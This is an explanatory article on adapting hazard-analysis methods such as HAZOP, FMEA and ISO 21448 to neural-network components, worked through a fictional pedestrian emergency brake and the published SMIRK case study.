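# Safety analysis of machine-learning systems: adapted hazard methods and formal models

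## What classical safety analysis assumes and what a neural component changes

Safety analysis studies how a system could harm people. Its central term is the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason is in a hazardous state, though nobody gets hurt unless another vehicle is following closely. Analysts look for hazards, trace their causes, judge how likely and severe the harm would be, and tell the designers what to change. Chemical plants, aircraft, railways and cars all go through some version of this process before they enter service.

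Engineers developed most of the standard safety analysis methods in the middle of the twentieth century for pumps, valves and relays, and later extended them to hand-written software. Some systems now also contain a neural component, a part whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a working group of aviation, railway and car companies, that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions determine that of a classical algorithm. Analysts have responded by adapting the older methods and adding mathematical models for questions those methods leave open, such as how often a network's errors will combine to cause a hazard.

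### The running example: a pedestrian emergency brake

One example recurs throughout, a pedestrian emergency brake in a passenger car. It has four parts:

- a camera network, that is, a forward camera with a neural network that marks the pedestrians in each picture;
- a radar, which measures the distance and closing speed of objects ahead but is poor at telling a person from a signpost;
- a fusion step, which combines the two reports into one estimate of what is ahead and how soon the car would reach it;
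- a brake controller, which applies the brakes when that time becomes too short.

The camera network is the only neural component, and programmers wrote the rest. The design is fictional, and its numbers are illustrative unless they have a citation.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a similar system in simulation, a pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK, and published it with its complete safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The radar first picks out an object on collision course, and a network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, with no central fusion step. In a workshop, the team identified two hazards: the system can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for something that is not one, which the team called ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no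 chance to counteract it. The designers therefore cannot assume that a network that reports pedestrians more readily makes the system safer.

Any judgement about such a brake depends on where the car drives. In the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) uses the term "operational design domain" for the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. SMIRK's conditions are deliberately easy: a rural single-lane road with clear markings, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, clear daylight with the sun overhead, and never more than one pedestrian. The running example has a harder domain, which covers paved public roads at up to 60 km/h, by day and night, including in rain and fog.

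### Four classical methods

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) came out of the chemical industry in the 1960s. A team takes each flow in a design, whether of liquid or data, and applies a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "no", "more" or "late". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what it would lead to. For example, if the message from the fusion step to the brake controller is late, the car brakes after the impact. The team records the deviations, causes, consequences and safeguards in a table.

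In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, called its failure modes, and trace each one to its effect on the whole system. The resulting worksheet usually ranks the failure modes so that the team knows which to deal with first.

Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. The analyst puts one hazard at the top of a diagram, say "no braking although a pedestrian is in the path", and works down through AND and OR gates to the lowest-level causes. The finished tree shows which combinations of causes are enough to produce the hazard. If each cause has a probability, the analyst can also compute the probability of the hazard.

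System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT, is the newest of the four. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. Analysts diagram a system's controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. They then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a given context because they are given, missing, mistimed or of the wrong duration. They use these to derive constraints on the design.

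### Where a network strains the premises

These methods rest on assumptions so common in mechanical engineering that people seldom state them. The assumptions are that each part has a written specification, that an analyst can consider the failure of one function while holding the others fixed, and that a part can fail in few enough ways to list. Quantitative analyses also assume that causes occur independently and at stable rates. No single method needs all of these assumptions. STPA needs the fewest, since a command can be unsafe even when every part works, but its analysts still want an account of how each controller decides, and a trained network doesn't provide one that people can read.

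One sentence can specify much of what the brake controller must do: brake fully if the time to collision falls below a stated threshold. Nobody can write such a sentence for the camera network, because nobody can state which arrangements of pixels amount to a pedestrian. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification of a learned component is in effect its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should receive a response between theirs.

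SMIRK has a specification of this kind. Its top-level requirement clearly states that the car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The specification also includes 4,928 simulated scenarios, in which eight human figures each walk 616 different routes, and another 100 scenarios with cones, spheres and other basic shapes. The only child is a boy and the only road worker is a man because the simulator's catalogue had no others. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians. If the network misses a wheelchair user, the car's behaviour is clearly a dangerous deviation, but a HAZOP team would struggle to name the intention from which the network deviated.

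A neural component can also combine functions that a conventional design would separate. In a conventional design, one module might find objects and another might classify them, and an FMEA could give each its own rows. SMIRK uses a detector from the YOLO family, in which a single network draws the boxes around objects and assigns their classes in one pass, so an analyst cannot treat one function as failed and the other as still working. The network's performance in different situations also comes from one shared training process. The National Academies point out that statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate with worse results on rare cases, so improving detection of ordinary daytime pedestrians can worsen detection at dusk. A guard around the network is not automatically separate from it either. If the brake has a fog detector that also uses machine learning and the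 same camera, the detector that should report when conditions are no longer safe makes errors of its own.

A network that detects pedestrians can be wrong in only a few ways: it can miss a pedestrian, report one who is not there, or put one in the wrong place. But the circumstances that produce these errors cannot be listed in full. A maintenance engineer knows most of the causes of a stuck valve, such as rust, dirt or a bent stem, whereas a network can miss a person because of an umbrella, a carnival costume, a low sun, a pushchair, or a background that happened to appear with empty roads in the training pictures. The National Academies give a well-known example of a misleading background, in which a classifier for bears and dogs treated snow as evidence for bears. They also stress that roads are an open world, where new kinds of object appear even inside the operational design domain.

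When an analyst wants to quantify risk, the most important assumption is that failure rates are stable. Reliability engineers know how often a relay fails because they have measured many relays. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) identifies such measurements of random failure, including mean time between failures, as the basis of hardware techniques like FMEA. The camera network's error rate, however, depends on the scenes in front of the camera. Suppose the network misses 1% of pedestrians in daylight and 10% on rainy nights. It misses 1.45% overall in a town where 5% of encounters happen on rainy nights and the rest in daylight. With the same weights, it misses 4.6% in a town where 40% happen on rainy nights.

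The literature is somewhat confused about where randomness enters. Training usually involves random choices, which fits Delseny and colleagues' description of learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic and Khlaaf's reference to the non-deterministic behaviour of models. In use, however, a network can be fully deterministic and give the same output for the same input, as Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*. If such a network misses the pedestrian in a picture, it will miss the pedestrian every time it is given that picture. The camera network's probability of error therefore depends mostly on which pictures it receives on the road, so any estimate of it depends heavily on the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs in use.

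The assumption of independence is weakened for the same reason. Borg and colleagues required that SMIRK's network miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. Suppose a network misses exactly 7% of them in single pictures. If the misses were independent, it would miss a pedestrian in five consecutive pictures less than twice in a million such sequences. But the camera delivers ten pictures a second, so five consecutive pictures show nearly the same scene. If whatever hid the pedestrian in the first picture still hides her in the fifth, the network misses her in all five, and this happens in 7% of sequences. A real network's rate lies between these extremes, which differ by a factor of about 40,000, and it cannot be worked out from the single-picture rate. SMIRK therefore has a separate requirement that, in 99% of five-picture sequences, the network miss a pedestrian within 80 m in no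 more than one picture.

### Hazards with nothing broken

ISO 26262 covers functional safety in cars, which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It assumes that the intended functionality is safe and that danger arises when the system departs from it, as ISO explains in the introduction to a later standard for hazards that occur without a malfunction. This assumption suits a cracked camera lens or a programming error that swaps left and right in the fusion step, but not a camera network that runs exactly as its developers trained it and still misses a man in a dark coat.

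ISO 21448 covers that gap, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Its main concept is the functional insufficiency, and there are two ways to have one. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour; ISO's example is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put the sign into the specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as the limited range of a sensor. In both cases something has to activate the insufficiency. This is the triggering condition, a specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates the system's hazardous reaction. (Both definitions extend to a system's inability to prevent or to catch foreseeable misuse by the driver.)

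ISO illustrates a triggering condition with an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the confusion, and the low accuracy of the perception is the performance insufficiency. In the running example, fog is the triggering condition and leads to the opposite error. It activates a weakness of the camera network, the network reports an empty road, and the car continues towards the pedestrian if the radar and the fusion step do not make up for the error. Harm follows if the driver does not react in time either. ISO calls an insufficiency single-point if it leads to hazardous behaviour on its own and multiple-point if it does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. Whether the camera network's weakness in fog is single-point or multiple-point therefore depends on the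 fusion rule as much as on the network.

The boundary with ISO 26262 is less clear than these examples suggest. Suppose careless annotators left pedestrians unlabelled in a tenth of the training images. Their mistake sounds like a fault, but its effect is a network with limited performance. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because the measures against them differ. That seems the right reason, since replacing a camera would fix a broken lens but would not help in fog.

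The analysis also has to account for insufficiencies that nobody has found yet. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. The aim is to reduce the risk from both hazardous groups. After decades of use, a valve may have almost no unknown hazardous scenarios left, but nobody can tell how many remain for a new neural network for camera images. ISO has had the 2022 edition of the standard marked for revision since October 2025.

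### Which software techniques carry over

Failures in ordinary software are systematic, with a definite cause in the design rather than random wear. Safety engineers therefore handle them through rigorous development and checking instead of failure rates. Khlaaf, in a report for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that this approach does not transfer to trained models. She says that static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing do not apply to them, and that equivalents are either missing or still under development. Her explanation, which I think most of the field shares, is that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An inspector could therefore read every line of the training program without finding out how the model responds to men in dark coats.

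The claim concerns only the trained model. Khlaaf wants to keep the usual techniques for the surrounding code, and cites a case in which an invalid number in that code led to uncontrolled acceleration. The claim is also rather sweeping, and dates from March 2023. Two years later, the National Academies wrote only that traditional code verification may not be sufficient for learned components. They acknowledged formal methods that certify a network against some classes of small, deliberate changes to an image, but noted that these classes are narrow and that the methods do not scale to large networks.

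Khlaaf is just as sceptical about hardware techniques, and considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI-based systems. Her objection is strong when a team assigns a network a fixed failure rate, as it would for a relay, but weaker when the team uses the FMEA worksheet only to ask what would happen if the camera network wrongly reported an empty road.

### What a stronger assumption is

The worksheet and the rate differ in their assumptions. Below, an assumption means a claim about the world or the network that a conclusion needs but the method itself cannot check. A stronger assumption requires more to be true before the conclusion holds.

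A hazard list requires few assumptions. An entry such as "camera network reports no pedestrian although one is present" is correct if this can happen, even if the team missed other hazards. But the list may be incomplete, and it doesn't give frequencies, which safety targets often specify. For the most critical systems, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give a target of around 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 114,000 years, and contrast it with the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent for AI. The two figures have different units, and most of the network's errors do no harm. Still, a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and at 99% accuracy the network gets 360 of them wrong. A hazard list cannot show whether the rest of the braking system can tolerate that many errors.

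A computed probability can address the question, but the analyst must know how the failures are related. Suppose that either sensor alone is enough to make the car brake, that the camera network misses 7% of pedestrians and that the radar misses 1%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.07% of pedestrians. If the camera network also misses every pedestrian the radar misses, the figure is 1%, and multiplying the two rates understates it by a factor of fourteen. The analyst has to learn which case applies by testing the two sensors together in the conditions in which the car will drive.

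The National Academies found that the validity of learned components rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, above all that the training data vary in every important way that new situations will. A developer can hold back some unusual objects from training and measure what percentage of them the brake's novelty detector catches. That percentage applies to unusual objects encountered after deployment only if they resemble the ones the developer thought to hold back.

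## Finding deviations with HAZOP guide words for data, training and network

Analysts usually start with a hazard list because it needs few assumptions, and HAZOP gives them a systematic way to write one. The method rests on the theory, stated in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), that risk events arise when a system deviates from what its designers or operators intended. This is difficult to apply to a neural component because it is hard to say what they intended it to do.

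### The procedure

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) describe four steps in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. People who know the system's design, operation and maintenance form a team and agree on the scope. They divide the system into nodes that each perform one function, and draw the flows of data and commands between them. They then list each node's attributes (the properties that could go wrong) and combine these with the guide words to get candidate deviations. Where a combination makes sense, they look for causes, consequences and mitigations.

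In the running example, the link from the radar to the fusion step can be a node, with closing speed as an attribute. "Less" closing speed means the radar reports 20 km/h although the car is approaching a pedestrian at 50 km/h. The fusion step then overestimates the time to collision, and the car brakes late. A possible cause is that the radar has measured a cyclist riding ahead of the car instead of the pedestrian. As a mitigation, the fusion step could check that the radar echo comes from the same direction as the pedestrian in the picture.

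A team working in a new field still has to work out which guide words to use. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic method for adapting them, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever starts the study. The team misses deviations if the set is too small and gets more combinations than it can discuss if the set is too large.

### HILLS and its three levels

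Qi and colleagues adapted HAZOP into HILLS, a method for systems with learned components. Their case study is an autonomous underwater vehicle that finds a dock by running a YOLO detector on its camera images. HILLS applies HAZOP separately at three levels. The system level has conventional nodes such as hardware and data transmission. The machine-learning lifecycle level covers developers' work, including data collection, labelling, preprocessing and the choice of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). The inner level covers the network itself. Each layer is a node if the network has at most five layers, and in larger networks the analysts group layers into blocks, such as feature extraction.

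Qi and colleagues call a hazard latent when it comes from a deviation below the system level, because it can cause harm only through the hardware. They assume that hazards are easier to mitigate at higher levels, so a team that has already dealt with every hazard at those levels can treat the network as a black box.

In a chemical plant, the guide word "less" could mean too little water. HILLS redefines three of the old guide words for the lifecycle level and adds five for the two machine-learning levels.

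| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS |
|---|---|
| part of (redefined) | an incomplete definition or setting |
| less, more (redefined) | a smaller or larger amount of data |
| wrong | a wrong setting or data value |
| invalid | an invalid value or flow of data, possibly in conflict with other components |
| incomplete | an incomplete data value |
| perturbed | data that an outside attacker has altered |
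| incapable | data that annotators can't fully label |

The new guide words vary in usefulness. "Incapable" points to a problem that a team might not think of, but "wrong" fits almost any mistake, so it does little to help the team think of specific ones.

One chain in the study starts when an annotator gives an object in a training picture the wrong label. The latent hazard is low prediction accuracy. Once the vehicle is in the water, low accuracy means misclassification, which Qi and colleagues name as a possible cause of crashing or of failing to turn before an obstacle. At the system level this amounts to an erratic trajectory, in which the vehicle moves into an unsafe area, but the reader has to infer this last link. The system-level rows printed in the paper list only missing or corrupted sensor data as causes of an erratic trajectory.

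### CV-HAZOP and the scene in front of the lens

HILLS has no nodes for fog, glare or dark clothing. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) had already addressed these in *CV-HAZOP* (CV for computer vision). They modelled vision as a flow of information in which light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, bounces off objects, enters a camera and ends up as data in an algorithm. They counted anything that loses information along the way as a visual hazard. Safety engineering uses "hazard" more narrowly, and under ISO 21448 many of the CV-HAZOP entries are possible triggering conditions.

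The model has seven locations, since the camera takes up two (optics and electronics) and interactions between objects have their own. The team described the locations with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium, and added ten guide words for space and time, such as "faster", to the seven standard ones. This gave 884 combinations of parameter and guide word. For each location, at least three co-authors worked through the combinations in parallel and then compared their answers. The work took a year and produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings. In his thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, Zendel (2023) gives the size of the published list as 1,470 entries.

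Zendel and colleagues used the list to examine test datasets for stereo vision, which estimates distance using two cameras. Six experts judged that 289 of its 947 entries were relevant to the task. Two editions of the Middlebury indoor set contained 34 and 57 of these hazards, and KITTI, a popular set of street scenes, contained 76, or about a quarter.

The team also checked whether the entries describe real difficulties. It ran six stereo algorithms and compared each one's error rate in the areas the experts had marked to its error rate over whole images. Error rates were higher in the marked areas for every algorithm on every dataset, by factors between 1.05 and 2.23. The KITTI figures are the least reliable, because the correct distances came from a laser scanner, which reflections and very dark surfaces disturb too.

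The generic wording was a weakness because different analysts could interpret the same entry in considerably different ways, as Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) report in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*. They therefore wrote a list of 117 entries specifically for stereo vision, and found that 50 of these were missing from all the datasets they examined. The missing entries included a cracked lens, dried mud on one camera, and a cloud of pollen or small leaves.

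The six algorithms from 2015 were all hand-written, so their errors are weak evidence about neural networks. *WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence with a driving dataset that marks the visual hazards for each test image. Its public results table includes three networks that assign every pixel to a class such as road or person. Particles in the air lower their scores by 22% to 42%, and underexposure by 20% to 28%. Smaller losses may be noise, because the formula cannot show a gain. It divides the lower of the mild and severe scores by the higher of the clean and mild scores, so the ratio never exceeds one. Zendel's thesis adds a significance test for one network, in which all but two of the hazards clearly reduced performance.

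### Four guide words on the brake's camera path

The brake's camera path runs from the air in front of the car to the fusion step, and its network also depends on the training images and labels. A team could fill in four rows of its worksheet as follows.

| Guide word and attribute | Cause | Consequence | Mitigation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "less" transparency of the air | Fog reduces the contrast of distant objects | The network reports an empty road with a pedestrian 40 m away | Measure visibility with a separate sensor and warn the driver below a set limit | Measure the miss rate at several fog densities |
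| "part of" the label definition | The instructions define a pedestrian as a person on foot | The network learns to treat wheelchair users as background | Widen the definition and relabel the pictures | Measure the miss rate on new pictures of wheelchair users |
| "wrong" colour order in preprocessing | The car's software swaps the red and blue channels | Detection gets worse without an error message | Use the same preprocessing code in training and in the car | Run one stored picture through both versions and compare the numbers |
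| "incapable" labels | Annotators can't tell whether a dark shape is a person, and skip the picture | Training and test data both lack the hardest night scenes | Stage night scenes and log where each pedestrian stands | Compare the miss rates on staged and ordinary night scenes |

The deviation in the last row affects the evidence as well as the car. A network could meet a limit of 7% missed pedestrians only because nobody labelled the pictures it would have failed on. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), which recommends HAZOP as a source of targeted tests, says that developers who test on synthetic images must show that the results hold for real ones. This applies to the fog test if the team adds the fog by computer.

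Each row covers one deviation, but several can occur together, such as fog, darkness and a dirty lens. The 289 stereo entries alone form 41,616 pairs. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns of this combinatorial explosion when CV-HAZOP is used to measure how completely a test set covers the risks. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), just six factors of camera wear and use give 108 combinations, and the paper leaves choosing the most critical ones to future work.

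A list of deviations can also serve as the skeleton of a probability estimate. *The missing link* (2021) proposes to take conditions from a filtered CV-HAZOP list and split all relevant drives among them, with a "nominal" group for drives to which no condition applies. For encounters with a pedestrian, the calculation would be:

P(miss) = Σ P(miss | condition) × P(condition)

The conditions must not overlap, so fog at night needs its own entry. If the team overlooks a deviation, the encounters it affects end up in the nominal group. Tests of the nominal group will then understate the miss rate unless they happen to include the overlooked circumstance.

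### Links that depend on the choice of words

Qi and colleagues also use guide words to connect the levels of HILLS. If the system level has "no action" and the lifecycle level has "no localisation", the team asks whether one causes the other because both contain "no". They also allow links between words of similar meaning, and between "no" and "part of", which they regard as inclusive. But they acknowledge that experts may choose different words for the same cause, and that the method handles only the ideal case of identical words.

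In the labelling chain, for example, the deviation is "wrong label", but the printed deviations that lead to an erratic trajectory are "no action" and "part of action", so the rule doesn't connect them. It would instead connect "wrong label" with the system-level deviation "wrong value", whose hazard in the table is loss of communication. A mislabelled training picture is very unlikely to cause that. The team would do better to trace what passes from one node to the next, here from the labels to the network's weights and then to the reported position of the dock. The paper also sketches a Bayesian network for such links, with illustrative probabilities. The group later turned to STPA with a method called DeepSTPA.

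### Is "too few layers" a deviation?

One inner-level row of HILLS concerns a feature-extraction block that works imprecisely. It lists the cause as "less layers" and the mitigation as using deeper ones. Having too few layers would be a deviation in the ordinary sense if the design specified fifty and an engineer built forty. Usually, however, there is no correct number, so "too few" can only mean that a deeper network would have performed better, which the developers don't know until they have trained one.

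HILLS lists the layers as a cause and "imprecise extracting" as the deviation, but a team can't identify that deviation either, because nobody has specified the right features. The row becomes usable if the team states its intention at the network's output, where it can measure the result. SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians within 50 m is such an intention, and a network that misses 12% deviates from it. Depth is one possible cause, which the team can test by training a deeper network on the same pictures. If the miss rate stays at 12%, the labels are a more likely cause. If it drops to 6%, the team still has to check that the deeper network finishes processing each picture before the next one arrives a tenth of a second later.

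### Signs of a poor HAZOP

Generic mitigations are the easiest sign to spot. The printed HILLS table lists the same mitigation for wrong labels and for data that annotators cannot label, which is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above X. This restates the goal without giving a value for X. For an unsuitable hyperparameter, the suggested mitigation is to keep monitoring it, which would reveal little if its value stays fixed. A reviewer can test a mitigation by moving it to a different row. If it fits equally well there, it is probably too vague to help a designer.

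Other rows make claims that can't be tested. The HILLS advice that kernel size should match dataset size doesn't specify how the two should relate, so no experiment could contradict it. Another row in the same table attributes "dying ReLU", in which some of a network's units output zero for every input and stop learning, to a learning rate that is too high. Developers can test this by counting the dead units, then retraining at a lower rate and counting again.

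A worksheet row can be testable even when there is little data to test it with. The protocol in *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) sorts test images for pedestrian detection into groups such as low light, blur and glare. If a group has too few images, the evaluators still report the result but note that the evidence is weak. A HAZOP worksheet could include the same note beside each test. The protocol takes some candidate tags, such as crowds or distant pedestrians, from another detector, which may miss the same people as the network under test. It therefore uses those tags only to select images and relies on annotations to measure performance.

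A tidy worksheet may still come from a team that doesn't understand the system well. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises for people who make safety decisions about advanced AI systems. In one, they search for unrecorded objections for 90 minutes without automated help, using guide words such as "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". In another, they look for two or three serious errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many to expect. A HAZOP leader could borrow the second exercise by inserting a false cause into the fog row and seeing whether the reviewers object.

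## Listing failure modes of a classifier and of its training pipeline with FMEA

FMEA includes a rule for deciding which problems a team should deal with first. HAZOP has no such rule, even though a HAZOP of the emergency brake could fill hundreds of rows. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), which applies FMEA to vehicle cameras, divides the procedure into four stages. Engineers identify all known or potential failure modes, establish the causes and effects of each, rank them by risk, and act on the riskiest.

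The team also has to decide whether to list the ways the trained camera network can give wrong outputs or the mistakes its developers can make while collecting pictures, training the network and testing it. Car makers make the same distinction when they carry out a design FMEA on a part, such as a brake disc that can crack, and a process FMEA on the factory that makes it, where a worker can tighten a bolt too little.

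### The risk priority number

Many teams rank failure modes by a risk priority number (RPN). As Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues explain in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, the team gives each failure mode three ratings and multiplies them:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Each rating usually runs from 1 to 10. Severity measures how serious the harm is, and occurrence measures how often the failure happens. Detection measures how easily the failure escapes notice, so a 10 means nobody would catch it in time.

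Multiplying the ratings can put failures in the wrong order. Suppose a team rates each failure by severity × occurrence × detection. One failure can kill a pedestrian but is rare and fairly easy to catch, so it gets 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. Another makes a warning light flicker and gets 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. A team that works down the list will repair the light first. Severity times occurrence is 20 for both, so a single point on the detection scale decides the order. The ratings are also only ranks, but multiplying them treats a severity of 10 as two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4, which nobody has shown to be true.

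Current automotive practice replaces the risk priority number with an Action Priority. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and the German industry association VDA published a joint FMEA handbook with a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of the three ratings, giving severity the most weight. Both failures above get a low priority in that table. The fatal one no longer ranks below the warning light, but its priority is still low because the team rated it as rare and easy to detect. Both schemes therefore depend heavily on the occurrence and detection ratings, which are hard to assign for a neural component.

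### CFMEA: confusions between classes as failure modes

*A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* (Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, 2019) applied FMEA to the trained model. It introduced Classification Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (CFMEA), in which the failure modes are confusions between classes. A network that distinguishes n classes can make n × (n − 1) confusions, because each class can be mistaken for any of the others. If a later version of the camera network has three classes (pedestrian, cyclist and background), it can make six confusions.

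| True class | Reported class | Likely behaviour of the car |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | background | does not brake, unless the radar alone is enough |
| cyclist | background | does not brake, unless the radar alone is enough |
| background | pedestrian | brakes for nothing |
| background | cyclist | brakes for nothing |
| pedestrian | cyclist | brakes, perhaps late, because it expects her to move out of the way faster |
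| cyclist | pedestrian | brakes, perhaps earlier than necessary |

CFMEA assesses the risk of confusing one class with another by tracing the effects of the error from perception to control. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist carries little risk if the controller brakes equally hard for both. The analysis also considers how uncertain the classification is and whether an attacker has manipulated the image. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki demonstrated the method on a network that assigns a class to every pixel, trained on Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes, and discussed how the results could guide improvements to the network.

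The same confusion can need different severity ratings at different distances. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 m a second and needs 12 m to stop if it decelerates at 8 m/s². If the network misses a pedestrian in one picture, it has more than thirty more pictures to detect her before the car must brake if she is 60 m away, but only about two if she is 15 m away. A worksheet for the brake should therefore have at least two rows for "pedestrian reported as background", one for near pedestrians and one for distant ones.

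Unlike most hazard lists, a list of confusions can be checked for completeness, but only with respect to the chosen classes. Someone on an electric scooter is neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist in the usual sense, and the table above has no row for this case. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) proposes deriving the classes from legal, safety and perceptual requirements. The legal categories apply to any object a car meets, including rare ones that developers often lump together as unfamiliar. The proposal rests on argument alone, and its usefulness for driving still needs validation, according to the paper.

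CFMEA starts from wrong outputs, so finding their causes takes a further step. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) sketches that step for a pedestrian detector, using an FMEA-like table that links classes of error to weaknesses in the model, their causes, and countermeasures during design or operation. The paper also describes safety assurance as the joint optimisation of properties that may conflict. Such conflicts are awkward for an FMEA because engineers usually act on one row at a time. For example, lowering the score at which the camera network reports a pedestrian improves the row for missed pedestrians but worsens the row for ghost braking. Retraining can change every row, so the team has to rate the whole table again for each new version of the network.

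### Hazard contribution modes: when a correct output is dangerous

A network can contribute to an accident even when its output is correct. Suppose the road bends and the car briefly points at a woman standing safely behind a crash barrier. The camera network correctly marks her as a pedestrian, and the car brakes hard in front of a lorry. CFMEA has no row for this case because its rows cover only confusions, which are always errors.

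In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) classify outputs by how they contribute to a hazard. Their four modes depend on whether the output was accurate and whether the developers could have expected such behaviour from what they saw during validation. They illustrate the modes with fictional cases.

| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
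| expected and accurate | a lane-keeping network correctly locates old markings that no longer apply, and the car drifts into the next lane |
| expected with error | sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car crosses it |
| unexpected and accurate | an unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, although the rules require both aircraft to bank right |
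| unexpected with error | a network misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

Their definitions of "accurate" and "failed" use different limits, and safety depends on a third. Suppose the developers of the lane-keeping network call an estimate of the distance to the lane boundary accurate if it is within 10 cm, and the requirement allows an error of 20 cm, but the car has only 5 cm to spare on a narrow road. An overestimate of 8 cm is then accurate but unsafe. An overestimate of 15 cm is inaccurate and unsafe but still meets the requirement. At 30 cm, the estimate violates the requirement, so the network has failed. An underestimate of 15 cm is also inaccurate, but harmless if the lane has room on the other side. An FMEA that lists only violations of the requirement would omit the 8 cm and 15 cm overestimates.

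Smith and colleagues want analysts to use these modes alongside FMEA. Neither list covers the other, because some failure modes never lead to a hazard and some hazardous outputs are not failures. The distinction between expected and unexpected modes is the weakest part of the scheme, because it depends on how well the developers did their work. For example, a dark coat at night is unexpected only if the team never tested for one. Smith and colleagues see little conceptual difference between the two, but they keep the distinction because the remedies differ. Developers can prevent much of what they expect with better data and training objectives, but they need runtime monitors and backup functions to handle what they don't expect.

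Dangerous behaviour can also arise from interactions between the network and the physical parts around it. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from the functions of a whole vehicle feature, so that engineers can trace risks across physical and AI components early in the design.

### ML FMEA: the training pipeline as a factory

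Schmitt and Seifert's group analysed the process that makes the model rather than the model itself. They published their method, ML FMEA, in April 2025 as a collaboration between Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. The method treats model development like a production line, on the theory that a good process yields a good model.

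The line has eleven steps:

1. write requests that state the problem and the data needed to solve it
2. record the data
3. bring the recordings from different vehicles and teams into one store
4. check them for gaps and errors
5. clean and rescale them for training
6. choose a type of model and train it
7. adjust its hyperparameters
8. analyse its performance and its errors
9. deploy it in the product
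10. validate the deployed model on unseen data
11. study how it performs in use

Deployment comes before final validation because developers often have to shrink or reshape a network to fit the car's processor and must then check that it still performs well.

For each step, Schmitt and colleagues describe what can go wrong and which established practices help. They list 37 potential failures in all. For instance, late data collection can leave a network with pictures from the wrong season, so a data request should state the season, place and time of day. Networks that keep learning after release could pick up behaviour that nobody has validated, so they suggest switching such learning off.

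The template puts this material into a standard process FMEA worksheet, which is free to download and adapt. It already lists the pipeline steps, failure modes, causes and mitigations, with guide words such as "missing" and "too little". The team adds the ratings, the recommended actions and the people responsible for them. The template still uses the RPN, which has the weakness described above.

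Several of the paper's mitigations fit their failures poorly. For delayed data, it recommends checking the data's quality, which does not reduce the delay. For an incorrect choice of algorithm, it recommends tuning the hyperparameters, but tuning only improves the algorithm already chosen. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), the developers recommended a better approach, training two or three kinds of model in the same way and comparing their results. The paper's text and template also differ on what counts as a failure. "Poor handling of missing values" is a failure in the text, but in the template it is a cause of the failure "insufficient data preprocessing". A team that enters it as both would count one problem twice.

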